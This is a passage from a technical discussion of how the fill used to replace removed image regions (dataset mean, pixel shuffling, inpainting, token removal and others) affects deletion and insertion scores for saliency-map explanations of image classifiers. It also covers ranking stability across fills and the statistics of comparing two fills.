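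Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the dataset mean, a random colour for each picture, and a random colour for each pixel. The results closely matched those for black. The random pixel colours are the closest option in their study to pixel shuffling, although shuffling would use the picture's own colours. This suggests that filling patches with pixel noise instead of a flat colour doesn't remove the bias in an ordinary ResNet-50. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise pictures that were blurred all over. The bias appeared with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide and was weaker for very large ones.

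Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16×16 patches from a ResNet-50's input in random order, and reported results for black, the ImageNet mean and layer masking. The values in both columns are areas under curves. Class entropy is higher when predictions are spread over more classes.

| Replacement | Accuracy | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 2.574 |
| ImageNet mean | 0.240 | 3.289 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 5.651 |

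If the entropies use natural logarithms, they correspond to an even spread over about 13, 27 and 285 classes. The dataset mean is somewhat better than black but much closer to it than to layer masking.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a simple way to detect the bias. If the fill only removed information, accuracy should fall more slowly when patches are removed in random order than when the most important ones are removed first. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment with grey squares, accuracy fell faster in random order. A tester can run the same check on any shuffle.

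Missingness bias can make a test of saliency maps useless. Jain and colleagues used LIME to produce maps for the ResNet-50, a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and the transformer. They also included a set of random maps. When they blacked out the image patches ranked highest in each map, the first ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four sets. When they tested the transformer by removing tokens, its own maps clearly did best.

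### The R-OMS score

Blücher and colleagues developed a score to compare fills without reference to any explanation method. They call it R-OMS, for "reference-out-of-model-scope". For a random removal order $\pi$ over $n$ segments, let $x^{(k)}_\pi$ be the picture after $k$ removals and $p$ the probability of the class that the network originally predicted. Then

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} p\left(x^{(k)}_\pi\right)\right]$$

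R-OMS is the average deletion score of the random-order control. Blücher and colleagues regard a high value as a sign that the network still makes reliable predictions on filled pictures. The score tracks the original class because a network may very confidently misclassify a half-grey goldfish picture as a crossword, and a measure based on the highest probability for any class would miss that error.

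They compared five fills: the dataset mean, patches from a random training picture, a flat colour chosen at random from the picture's own, simple inpainting from nearby pixels, and inpainting with a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content. They also varied the network and the number and shape of the segments. The fill mattered more than twice as much as any other choice, with a typical spread in R-OMS of 0.188 between fills, compared with 0.074 between segment numbers, 0.055 between networks and 0.037 between segment shapes.

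None of the five fills is a shuffle. The closest fills a whole segment with one colour drawn from the picture, whereas pixel shuffling would fill it with many. The training-picture patches are pieces of real photographs, yet this fill had low R-OMS scores, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to contradictory evidence from the original picture and the inserted patches. Shuffling patches within a picture may therefore also give a network contradictory evidence, although patches from the same picture should contradict each other less.

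R-OMS is seriously limited as a way to choose between mean colours and shuffling, because a fill can score well without removing any information. Putting the original pixels back would give the highest possible reliability. The same flaw would raise the scores of the patch mean, which barely lowered the class probability for Sokol and Flach's dog image, and of shuffling pixels within small patches. A tester who uses R-OMS should also record the probability of the original class when the fill covers the whole picture. If that probability is still high, the R-OMS score partly reflects image content that the fill left behind.

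Information can also leak through the shape of the mask. The dataset mean and the other two simple fills scored higher when the segments followed object outlines, which Blücher and colleagues link to this leak.

### Whether a fill should suit the network

The R-OMS experiments support Picard and colleagues' claim that no colour is free of information for every network. Blücher and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s that had been trained differently, using pictures divided into 200 segments. When they filled segments with the dataset's mean colour, the network with standard training soon stopped predicting the original class. The one with modern training kept predicting it confidently even when grey covered much of the picture. Blücher and colleagues think the altered pictures used in modern training taught the network to ignore flat patches.

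The effect of shuffling also depends on how the network was trained. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, the ResNet-50 with modern training was much more robust to shuffled patches than the one with basic training. The unfamiliarity of both kinds of replacement therefore varies between networks, and a result for one ResNet-50 may not hold for another. A tester should measure the replacement's effect on the network they are using.

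The evidence is a reason to check a fill on each network, but not to design a separate fill for each one. With custom fills, the deletion test would end at a different image for each network. Comparisons of explanation methods on one network would still be fair, but scores would be harder to compare across networks.

### Whether a fill should depend on the picture

Picard and colleagues argue against picture-dependent fills with a well-known example from the paper that introduced LIME, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If an inpainting model fills the gaps, it paints snow whether the snow or the dog was removed. The classifier still has the evidence it relies on, so a map that correctly highlights the snow gets a poor deletion score.

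This is a good objection to inpainting, where the fill depends on the *surviving* pixels. A fill can also depend on the *removed* pixels, which leaks information more directly. The table separates the two cases.

| Replacement | Uses removed pixels | Uses surviving pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | no | no |
| Patch from another picture | no | no |
| Inpainting | no | yes |
| Mean of the surviving pixels | no | yes |
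| Image mean | yes | yes |
| Patch mean | yes | no |
| Pixels shuffled within a patch | yes | no |
| Removed patches shuffled among themselves | yes | no |
| Pixels or patches from a shuffled copy of the image | yes | yes |

Whether dependence on the surviving pixels is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. Blücher and colleagues distinguish conditional fills, which match the surviving pixels, from marginal fills, which ignore them. Averaging over conditional fills gives the prediction that follows from the surviving pixels alone:

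$$p(c \mid x_S) = \int p(c \mid x_S, x')\, p(x' \mid x_S)\, dx'$$

Here $x_S$ is the part of the image that is kept and $x'$ is possible content for the removed part. If the rest of the picture already implies snow, removing one snowy patch shouldn't change this prediction, because the patch added no information. But a deletion test of a saliency map is meant to show whether the network used that patch, so it must break the link between the patch and its surroundings. Picard and colleagues are therefore right to reject inpainting for the husky.

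A replacement that depends on the removed pixels does more harm the more it reveals about them. Using each patch's mean colour or shuffling pixels within patches leaves a mosaic of the picture, and shuffling whole patches leaves recognisable parts, so excluding these methods is reasonable. The image mean reveals far less. A 16×16 patch makes up 1/196 of a 224×224 picture, so even a patch 200 brightness levels above the average of the rest would raise the image mean by only about one level. Shuffling pixels across the whole image reveals only the colour histogram, which seems to help networks little with ordinary photographs.

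A ban on all fills that depend on the picture would therefore needlessly exclude the image mean and pixel shuffling across the image. Both fills still have a disadvantage in the husky example. The image mean of a snowy photograph is close to white, and its shuffled pixels are mostly white, so a network that relies on snow might respond to the filled areas as snow. The ImageNet mean would leave grey squares there instead.

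The rule is also too weak to guarantee good removal. The dataset mean satisfies it completely but can still leave an object's outline visible or fail to hide a grey object.

### Alternatives to mean colours and shuffles

**Token removal** leaves out the tokens for the removed patches, which is possible because a vision transformer can process any number of tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings. Jain and colleagues found that retraining a transformer with half its tokens missing hardly changed how it reacted to missing tokens, which suggests that the original network already handled them normally. When they removed people from 21,634 photographs in a separate experiment, the transformer's predictions for other objects changed less than a ResNet-50's did under black fill. The method needs no fill colour and creates no artificial edges, but it works only for transformers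 and can't remove less than a whole token. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that the removed area touched, so removing an irregular segment also removed a little of the picture around it.

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to do something similar for convolutional networks. Before each layer, it extends the visible part of the picture a few pixels into the removed area, giving each new pixel the average of its visible neighbours so that the filters aren't applied across a sharp edge. With this method, a ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly when half the 16×16 patches were removed at random.

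Smoothing the edge was essential to layer masking. Averaged over several types of segments and removal orders, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.440 for the grey ImageNet mean and 0.560 for layer masking, but layer masking fell to 0.450 when the border was filled with zeros at each layer instead. Much of the harm from a grey fill may therefore come from its borders rather than its interior. Layer masking requires changes to the network's internal computation, so a tester who can only submit images and read the scores cannot use it.

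**Inpainting.** Of the five fills in Blücher and colleagues' study, diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS scores. Its scores and the network's internal activations were also close to those for token removal in a vision transformer. This is good evidence that the inpainted pictures look normal to the network, but it doesn't answer the husky objection. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a generative model filling in a dog's missing snout may well draw another snout. Picard and colleagues show that two very different masks, one random and one structured, can lead to nearly the same reconstruction. The maps that produced those masks would then get similar deletion scores because of the inpainting model rather than the classifier.

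ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", makes the fill familiar by training a new network on images whose top-ranked pixels have been replaced. A larger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Retraining helped in Jain and colleagues' experiment. After they trained a ResNet-50 on images with half their patches blacked out, its own LIME maps outperformed the others. But a retrained network may not behave like the original.

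*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) adds another objection. The researchers removed 90% of the pixels from pictures in three small datasets. Under ROAR, all three explanation methods they tested did worse than random removal. They attribute this to what they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the picture, and the new network learns to use them.

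A pixel with a negative score can still be relevant to the class. Suppose that a patch of orange scales raises the goldfish logit by 1 and the logit of another orange fish by 2. If each class had a probability of 50% without the patch, adding it lowers the goldfish probability to 27%. The patch therefore gets a negative score for goldfish, although a network trained on the pixels that remain after removal could use it to recognise a goldfish.

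Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and fine-tuning only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it changes the original network much less. They defend the approach partly on the grounds that Integrated Gradients then ranks first among the three methods, as they expect from theory. This is weak support because they replace removed pixels with the same reference value that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it an advantage.

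Retraining could still help to compare mean colours with shuffling. Training and testing a network on fully replaced pictures would show how much class information each fill leaves behind, largely without the effect of unfamiliarity. With the dataset mean, all the pictures would be identical and accuracy would be no better than chance. If pixels were shuffled across the image, any accuracy above chance would have to come from the colour histogram.

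**An optimised image.** Picard and colleagues' own solution is to compute a fill for each network. They start from the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, $a$, and search for phases $\theta$ that bring the features in the penultimate layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \left\lVert g\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(a e^{i\theta})\right)\right\rVert^2$$

The inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image. If the search succeeds completely, the last layer receives only zeros, and the logits equal that layer's fixed bias terms. The resulting images look very different across networks. Picard and colleagues report that these images remove more information than the ordinary fills while staying closer to the training data.

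The advantage in removal is partly built in, because Picard and colleagues judge removal by logit energy, which falls when the search drives the features to zero. The search also considers only the complete image, but halfway through a deletion test the picture is part goldfish and part optimised texture, with borders between them. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution, so two testers could end up with different fills for the same network unless they share the image.

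## Whether the choice changes which explanation method ranks best

The choice of fill can change every saliency map's score without changing which map scores best. In the toy model that recognises parts, filling gaps with patches from a shuffled copy raised the deletion score by 3.5 for every removal order, so the ranking of the maps stayed the same. Anyone choosing between explanation methods needs to know whether real networks also give the same ranking with mean colour as with shuffling.

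### Rankings under eleven fills

Picard and colleagues ranked explanation methods by both scores on their two networks, using 14,000 saliency maps and eleven fills for the ResNet50V2, and 6,000 maps and nine fills for the vision transformer. The deletion ranking changed a lot from fill to fill, and just as much on the transformer as on the ResNet50V2. The insertion ranking was much more stable than the deletion ranking on the ResNet50V2, but it depended more on the fill on the transformer.

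These results don't settle whether mean colour and shuffling rank explanation methods differently. Picard and colleagues chart the rankings and describe the overall pattern, but their text doesn't directly compare the dataset mean with pixel shuffling or measure the agreement between any two fills. Mean colour and shuffling might produce similar rankings, with the noise and frequency fills causing most of the changes, or their rankings might differ more than those of any other pair. The code is public, so another researcher could run the comparison.

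It is also hard to tell how many of the rank changes are larger than chance. Two methods with nearly equal scores can swap ranks after a small change in either score, and the number of images behind each method's rank is unclear. The main text describes more than 15 methods tested on more than 2,000 images each, which would take over 30,000 maps, but the total for the ResNet50V2 rankings is 14,000.

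Picard and colleagues attribute the stable insertion ranking to the unfamiliar pictures at the start of the test, which favour the same methods whichever fill is used.

Results from Blücher and colleagues suggest another explanation. If a fill quickly destroys the evidence for a class even when the tester removes regions in random order, a good map can beat that random order only slightly on deletion but by much more on insertion. For example, if the random-order control averages 0.2, a perfect map can beat it by at most 0.2 on deletion but by up to 0.8 on insertion. Blücher and colleagues found that as the control's average score rose, the gaps between the curves of different explanation methods grew for deletion (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank for insertion (−0.92). Scores that lie close together are easy to reorder, so fills that quickly destroy the class evidence would make deletion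 rankings unstable and insertion rankings stable, as happened on the ResNet50V2.

The transformer results only partly fit this explanation. In the tests by Blücher and colleagues, a vision transformer was about as robust to fills as the ResNet-50 with modern training. Insertion would then separate the explanation methods less clearly, and its ranking was less stable on the transformer. But the deletion ranking should also have become more stable, and it didn't.

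### Single pixels and larger patches

In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues measured how well rankings of explanation methods agree across fills. They scored nine explanation methods and three dummy maps (a random map, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre) on 2,000 ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50. They filled removed pixels with black, white or one of two kinds of random value. For each pair of fills, they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the two rankings agree about every pair of methods and −1 when they disagree about every pair.

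When Stassin and colleagues ranked and removed pixels individually, Kendall's τ between the rankings of the twelve maps was below 0.2 for some pairs of fills. When they removed 14×14-pixel patches, it was above 0.85 for every pair of fills. Without ties, two rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs of maps. Twelve maps make 66 pairs, so the rankings disagree on about 26 of them when τ is 0.2 and about five when τ is 0.85. Stassin and colleagues tested neither mean colour nor shuffling, but they did at least compare a flat fill (black) with noise (random values).

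Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, compared zero, mean and blur fills and also found that patch size matters. When they deleted single pixels, the fill greatly changed the scores of gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients and Saliency, but had much less effect on Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so its top-ranked pixels form solid regions, whereas those of gradient maps are scattered across the picture. A study could therefore underestimate the fill's effect if it tested only smooth maps, or overestimate it if it tested only gradient maps.

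Wang and Wang conclude that the choice of fill can have a negligible effect if the test removes large patches. In a test with random removal, predictions fell faster when the patches were small, and the gap between zero and blur fills shrank as the patches grew.

Their scores for eight explanation methods support this for most networks. They cut each picture into 49 patches, 32 pixels wide, and subtracted the deletion score from the score for removing the least important patches first. On ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, the eight methods rank in the same order under all three fills. On VGG-16 and MobileNetV3, only neighbouring methods swap places. On AlexNet, the oldest of the six networks, the top method changes. Information Bottleneck Attribution, which adds noise inside a network to find the image regions its prediction depends on, ranks first under one fill and fifth under the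 other two, where RISE ranks first.

This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same when the fill changes between zero, mean and blur. It may not extend to shuffling, because none of these fills adds noise or moves parts of the picture. Larger patches might even increase the disagreement between mean colour and patch shuffling, since a large patch can still contain recognisable parts after being moved.

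Wang and Wang also object to judging the deletion test by how consistently it ranks explanation methods, because researchers use the same test to judge those methods. To avoid this circularity, they search directly for the removal order with the best score. Their search, called TRACE, repeatedly swaps two patches in the order and uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse order so that the search doesn't get stuck. With 16 patches, the result came very close to a bound that no order can beat.

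With 49 patches on the ResNet-18, TRACE scored between 31.7 and 33.8, depending on the fill, while the best explanation method scored between 16.2 and 17.4, only about half of the achievable score. The best achievable score hardly depends on the fill, although two fills can have different best orders with equally good scores.

TRACE also shows that as the patches shrink, the order with the lowest deletion score becomes noisy and stops resembling a map of the object. Wang and Wang attribute this to the search finding removals that lower the class probability by making the picture unfamiliar, without removing much relevant content. An explanation method that scatters its top-ranked pixels could lower its deletion score in the same way.

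### Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score

Blücher and colleagues tested how often rankings change by combining their five fills with four segment counts, from 25 to 5,000, and two ResNet-50s. They used each of the 40 resulting set-ups to rank six explanation methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet pictures. Deletion produced 17 different rankings and insertion 23.

Integrated Gradients shows how large the changes can be. The table compares it with Saliency and with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst.

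| Fill | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from training pictures | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

Factors other than the fill also contribute to the variation across the 40 set-ups. For deletion, the number of segments and the fill were equally good predictors of how far a ranking departed from the most common one. The network also varied, and rankings can legitimately change with the network because two networks may rely on different image regions.

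Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two scores into the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG. Let $R$ be the average score of the random-order control, which is the same for both tests under a fixed substitute. A map's gain over the control is $A_{\text{ins}}-R$ on insertion and $R-A_{\text{del}}$ on deletion. Adding the two gains cancels $R$:

$$\text{SRG} = (A_{\text{ins}}-R)+(R-A_{\text{del}}) = A_{\text{ins}}-A_{\text{del}}$$

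The first map in the four-patch goldfish example has an insertion score of 0.70 and a deletion score of 0.325, so its SRG, the difference between the two, is 0.375. A random map has an average SRG of zero. Wang and Wang used the same measure under another name for their eight methods.

Across the 40 set-ups, SRG gave only seven different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. SRG scores were also steadier, with a variance of 0.0005 for LRP, compared with 0.0110 for the deletion gain and 0.0128 for the insertion gain.

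### What the subtraction can cancel

The linear model shows which effects of a fill SRG removes. Let $W$ be the average drop below the intact score along the deletion curve, so that the deletion score is $f(x)-W$. The insertion curve rises above the score of the fully replaced image $r$ by the same average amount. The insertion score is therefore $f(r)+W$, and

$$\text{SRG} = 2W-\bigl(f(x)-f(r)\bigr)$$

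All maps of the same picture share $f(x)$ and $f(r)$, so deletion, insertion and SRG rank the maps identically under any one fill. If a new fill changes the deletion ranking, it therefore changes the SRG ranking too. In the two-pixel example, removing pixel 1 first gives an SRG of 0.15 with black and −0.225 with the image mean, while removing pixel 2 first gives −0.15 and 0.225, so the better map still depends on the fill.

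SRG cancels any effect that is equal for every patch. In the parts model, the map with removal order A, B, C, D has a deletion score of 1.875 and an insertion score of 5.125 when the fill is the image mean. With whole patches from a shuffled copy, the scores rise to 5.375 and 8.625. Insertion minus deletion is 3.25 in both cases. SRG can therefore correct for the class evidence that patch shuffling leaves in the picture if each gap receives the same amount on average, but not for a fill that hides some patches better than others.

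The extra stability that Blücher and colleagues found must therefore come from ways real networks differ from a linear model. One likely source is the limit on how far a score can improve. When deletion scores bunch together near the bottom of the scale, insertion scores are usually well spread, so the sum of the two gains still separates the methods.

### Why two tests of SRG disagree

Picard and colleagues computed SRG for twelve explanation methods and ten fills on the ResNet50V2, and found that the ranking still depended on the fill. They call the SRG ranking as unstable as those from deletion and insertion, which is odd because they also found insertion fairly stable on this network. They attribute the disagreement with the earlier study to its fills, which they think remove little information.

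This explanation is plausible for most of the five fills, since the dataset mean leaves outlines and both kinds of inpainting put plausible content back. It is less convincing for patches from training pictures, because SRG rankings stayed consistent with that fill even though it quickly stopped the network from predicting the original class. The fill is strong when measured by the probability of the original class, but it may be weak when measured by the size of the logits, as Picard and colleagues do, because the inserted patches contain evidence for other classes. Their explanation could still be right, but only if rankings become unstable when the logits shrink, and not merely when the network loses the original class. They didn't test this separately.

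The two studies differ in other ways that could matter as much:

- Twelve methods form 66 pairs, whereas six methods and a random control form 21, so the later study had three times as many chances for a swap.
- Blücher and colleagues averaged each map within segments before ranking them, which smooths out some of the scattered detail in gradient maps.
- The networks and most of the explanation methods were different.
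- One study counted distinct rankings and the other described charts, so there is no common measure of how unstable SRG was in each.

Wang and Wang's scores suggest that patch size or the choice of network is the explanation, since the same difference gave nearly identical rankings on five of their six networks. But they didn't use a strong fill such as noise either. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding pixel shuffling and noise to the original five fills while keeping the network, methods and patches fixed. If the SRG ranking changed only with the added fills, Picard and colleagues would be right.

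### Methods that use the test's own fill

Many explanation methods, including Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients, need their own fill. If the deletion test uses the same fill, the method has in effect already measured the changes it will be tested on, as Integrated Gradients does in the linear model.

Blücher and colleagues measured this advantage on an ordinary ResNet-50 with 25 segments. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each set of maps with all four. The table shows how much lower each map's SRG was than that of the map whose fill matched the test.

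| Fill used to make the map | Tested with dataset mean | Tested with training-picture patches | Tested with a flat colour from the picture | Tested with simple inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training-picture patches | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Flat colour from the picture | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| Simple inpainting | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

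The matching map scored better in three of the four tests, by up to 0.07, and negligibly worse in the fourth. In the test with simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the dataset mean, while LRP scored 0.35. Shapley values beat LRP with either fill, which Blücher and colleagues take as reassurance that the fill doesn't dominate the result. The fill could still change the ranking of closer methods, since one scoring 0.43 would have beaten Shapley values with the dataset mean but lost to them with the matching fill.

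The flat colour drawn from the picture is the closest of these fills to pixel shuffling. Maps made with the dataset mean lost only 0.007 when tested with the flat colour, and maps made with the flat colour lost only 0.011 when tested with the dataset mean. This suggests that pixel shuffling and mean colour might also rank such maps similarly, although shuffled patches contain noise that flat patches lack.

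In mean-colour tests, methods that hide regions with zeros after normalisation, and so with the dataset mean, have an advantage over methods that use no fill, such as LRP or Grad-CAM. Few methods hide regions by shuffling, so a shuffled test is less likely to use the same fill as one of the methods being compared. In a linear model, though, a method that fills with the image mean would do just as well in a shuffled test, because both fills produce the same expected drop in the model's output.

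A match between explanation method and test may also have affected the results of another study. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested four networks that classify defects on silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. They paired each network with an explanation method suited to its structure and deleted pixels by setting them to zero. A small vision transformer with Attention Rollout, which combines the network's attention weights across layers, scored 0.211 on the deletion test. The other three networks, all with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When Jia and colleagues used RISE on all four networks instead, every score fell to about 0.1.

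They treat RISE as a neutral control because it needs no access to a network's internals. But their version of RISE multiplies hidden pixels by zero, which gives the same fill as the deletion test, so some of its lead may come from this match.

Jia and colleagues also repeated the test with blur instead of zero, and the order of the networks reversed. However, each score was for a pair of a network and a method. A network that tolerates blur well would have a higher deletion score with any map, so the reversal doesn't show that two methods would swap places on the same network.

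### Choosing the fill to favour a method

If the fill can change which method ranks best, a researcher can choose one that makes a favoured method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, treat this as an attack on the evaluation. In their example with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lower scores are better. With uniform noise as the fill, Saliency ranked first (20.23), ahead of Kernel SHAP (23.94) and LRP (25.19). With blur, LRP ranked first (19.31), ahead of Saliency (22.96) and Kernel SHAP (24.87). Both fills are common in the literature, so reporting only one would arouse no suspicion.

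They describe two versions of the attack. In the simpler one, the attacker searches a list of acceptable settings for the one that gives a chosen method its best score. In the other, the attacker also tries to make the competitors look worse, by maximising

$$F(e_m)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'})$$

where $F$ is the evaluation score, with higher values better, $e_m$ is the favoured method's map and the sum covers all the others. With three or more methods, this formula has a flaw. A setting that lowers every score by 1 raises the total by the number of methods minus two, even though the ranking hasn't changed. Dividing the sum by the number of competitors would fix this.

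A research team can also bias the ranking without intending to cheat, if it tries several fills while developing a new method and keeps the one with which the method seems to work. The published ranking would look the same as a deliberately manipulated one.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks methods across many settings instead of one, and Stassin and colleagues advise using several fills. A method is then less likely to rank first because of one lucky choice, but the selection of settings can still favour one method over another. Suppose that method A wins with any flat colour and method B wins with shuffling or noise. If the settings are black, white, grey and pixel shuffling, A's average rank is 1.25 and B's is 1.75. If they are grey, pixel shuffling and two kinds of noise, the averages are reversed. A narrow win also counts as much as a clear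 one, because only the order of the methods affects their ranks.

The remedy works better if the tester chooses the list of fills before seeing any results and gives each family equal weight. With only mean colour and shuffling, A and B would tie in this example, and reporting the two rankings separately would be more informative than reporting the tie.

### What a change in ranking implies

Picard and colleagues conclude from the changing rankings that deletion is unreliable for comparing explanation methods. This follows if deletion is meant to measure the same thing whichever fill is used. But each fill may test something different about the network, in which case the rankings could differ without any of them being wrong. Jia and colleagues take a similar position, treating faithfulness (how well a map reflects what the network used) as a property of the network, the explanation method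 and the fill together.

Suppose a patch of the goldfish's flank adds 3 to the goldfish logit through its orange colour, and a patch with a fin adds 2 through its outline. A grey fill removes both colour and outline, so the logit drops by 3 for the flank and 2 for the fin, and a map scores better if it ranks the flank first. Shuffling the pixels inside each patch keeps the colour but destroys the outline, so the logit drops by 0 for the flank and 2 for the fin, and a map scores better if it ranks the fin first. Both rankings are correct, because the grey fill tests whether the network depends on a patch's content, while the shuffle tests whether it depends on how that content is arranged. Shuffling pixels across the whole image would replace most of the orange with the colour of the water, so it would probably give the same ranking as the grey fill.

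In the wafer maps, zero is the value for the area outside the wafer, so filling with zero roughly tests what the network would predict if the replaced chips weren't there. Blurring mixes the values of neighbouring chips into values that never occur in the original maps, so it is hard to say what it tests.

The reply that different rankings answer different questions works only if the network responds to the change the tester intended. When a ResNet-50 sees scattered grey squares on a picture of a goldfish and predicts a crossword, the result no longer shows how the network uses the goldfish's colour or outline. Some changes in ranking are therefore artefacts, and using this reply to explain them would excuse a faulty test. Researchers who give the reply must also say which question they asked. A paper that presents one deletion score as a measure of faithfulness in general can't use this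 defence.

A stable ranking doesn't prove that a test is good. In the study by Stassin and colleagues, the patch-based test's rankings agreed well across fills, yet it ranked the random dummy map well on the ResNet-50. Picard and colleagues distrust insertion even though its ranking was stable. Blücher and colleagues use as their reference the most common ranking among the set-ups they chose, but a majority of those set-ups could share the same bias.

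A fairer check of reliability compares fills that test the same thing. Two random draws of the same pixel shuffle should give the same ranking, and so should the ImageNet mean and a slightly different grey. If the ranking changes within either pair, the differences between the methods are too small for the test to measure, or the network is reacting to accidental details of the fill. If the ranking stays the same within both pairs but changes between grey and shuffling, those two fills probably test different things.

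## Testing whether two replacements give different scores

Scoring one explanation method with mean colour and then with shuffling will almost always give two different averages. A statistical test can show whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, but not whether it has anything to do with the saliency maps, because two replacements can give different scores for any map. Picard and colleagues report no significance tests for their eleven replacements.

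### One difference per image

Let $M_i$ be the deletion score of image $i$ with mean colour, and let $S_{ir}$ be its score with the $r$-th of $R$ shuffles. The tester averages the shuffles and subtracts:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} S_{ir} - M_i$$

A positive $d_i$ means the image's deletion score is higher, and so worse, with shuffling. The test uses one $d_i$ for each of the $n$ images.

The saliency map has to stay the same under both fills. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) tried several reference pictures for an explanation method that needs one. The maps looked much the same, but their insertion and deletion scores changed considerably. If the reference picture changed along with the fill, $d_i$ would include the effect of changing the map as well as the effect of changing the test.

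Subtracting within each image removes variation that has nothing to do with the fill. A goldfish that takes up the whole frame may have a high deletion score with either fill, and a tiny one among weeds a low score. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, recommends comparing explanation methods image by image for this reason, since the scores vary widely with the size of the important region. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the benefit for two language models that answer the same questions. Applied to two fills, his formula for the standard error of the average difference is

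$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_S^2 + SE_M^2 - 2\rho\, SE_S\, SE_M}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores across images. Suppose that both scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 over 200 images and a correlation of 0.875. Treating them as two unrelated samples gives a standard error of 0.020, and pairing them gives 0.007.

### Extra shuffles are not extra images

The average difference is uncertain because the tester has used only some of the possible images and only some of the possible shuffles. Let $s_b$ be the standard deviation of the true difference between images, and $s_w$ the standard deviation between shuffles of one image. The standard error is

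$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_b^2 + s_w^2/R}{n}}$$

More images shrink both terms, while more shuffles shrink only the $s_w^2$ term. The table uses $s_b = 0.10$ and $s_w = 0.06$, and counts one mean-colour curve per image plus one curve per shuffle.

| Images | Shuffles per image | Standard error | Curves to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.0082 | 400 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0073 | 1,200 |
| 200 | no limit | 0.0071 | no limit |
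| 600 | 1 | 0.0048 | 1,200 |
| 800 | 1 | 0.0041 | 1,600 |

Running one shuffle on 600 images takes the same compute as running five shuffles on 200 images, and gives a much smaller error. Extra shuffles are worthwhile when images are scarce or maps take a lot of compute. If making one map takes as much compute as $m$ curves, about $R = (s_w/s_b)\sqrt{m+1}$ shuffles per image will reach a given standard error with the least compute. This gives one shuffle when maps take almost no compute, and three when a map takes as much as 24 curves.

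Miller derives the same split for language models that answer each question several times. In his example with right-or-wrong answers, six attempts per question cut the variance by five ninths, and more attempts can cut it by at most two thirds. With the values in the table, shuffling accounts for only 26% of the variance at $R = 1$, so repeated shuffles can reduce it by at most 26%.

A common mistake is to count every shuffle as a separate image. With 200 images and five shuffles each, the tester would have 1,000 differences and compute a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0136/1000} = 0.0037$, half the correct value. If the fills had the same average score, the tester would then find a difference about 32% of the time with a test at the 5% level. The underestimate gets worse with more shuffles, and with 100 per image, the computed standard error would be less than an eighth of the correct one.

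The tester can avoid this mistake by dividing the standard deviation of the $n$ averaged differences by $\sqrt{n}$, because the result already includes both kinds of variation in the right proportions. The tester needs separate values of $s_b$ and $s_w$ only to plan a later experiment. The average variance between shuffles of the same image estimates $s_w^2$, and subtracting $s_w^2/R$ from the variance of the $d_i$ gives $s_b^2$.

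Fixing the random seed makes a shuffling result repeatable, but a different seed would have given a different result. If the tester uses the same permutation for every image, the standard error can't show how the choice of permutation affected the scores.

Images can also be near-copies of each other, such as frames from one video. Miller shows the effect of similar overlap in language model evaluations using DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34. A tester with ten frames from each video should average the differences within each video and count each video as one observation.

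### Four ways to test the difference

In an invented example, the two replacements give scores that differ by 0.06, 0.04, 0.09, −0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.02 and −0.05 on eight images. The average difference is 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.045 and a standard error of 0.016.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | The average difference over all such images is zero | Independent images; a roughly normal average | p = 0.091 |
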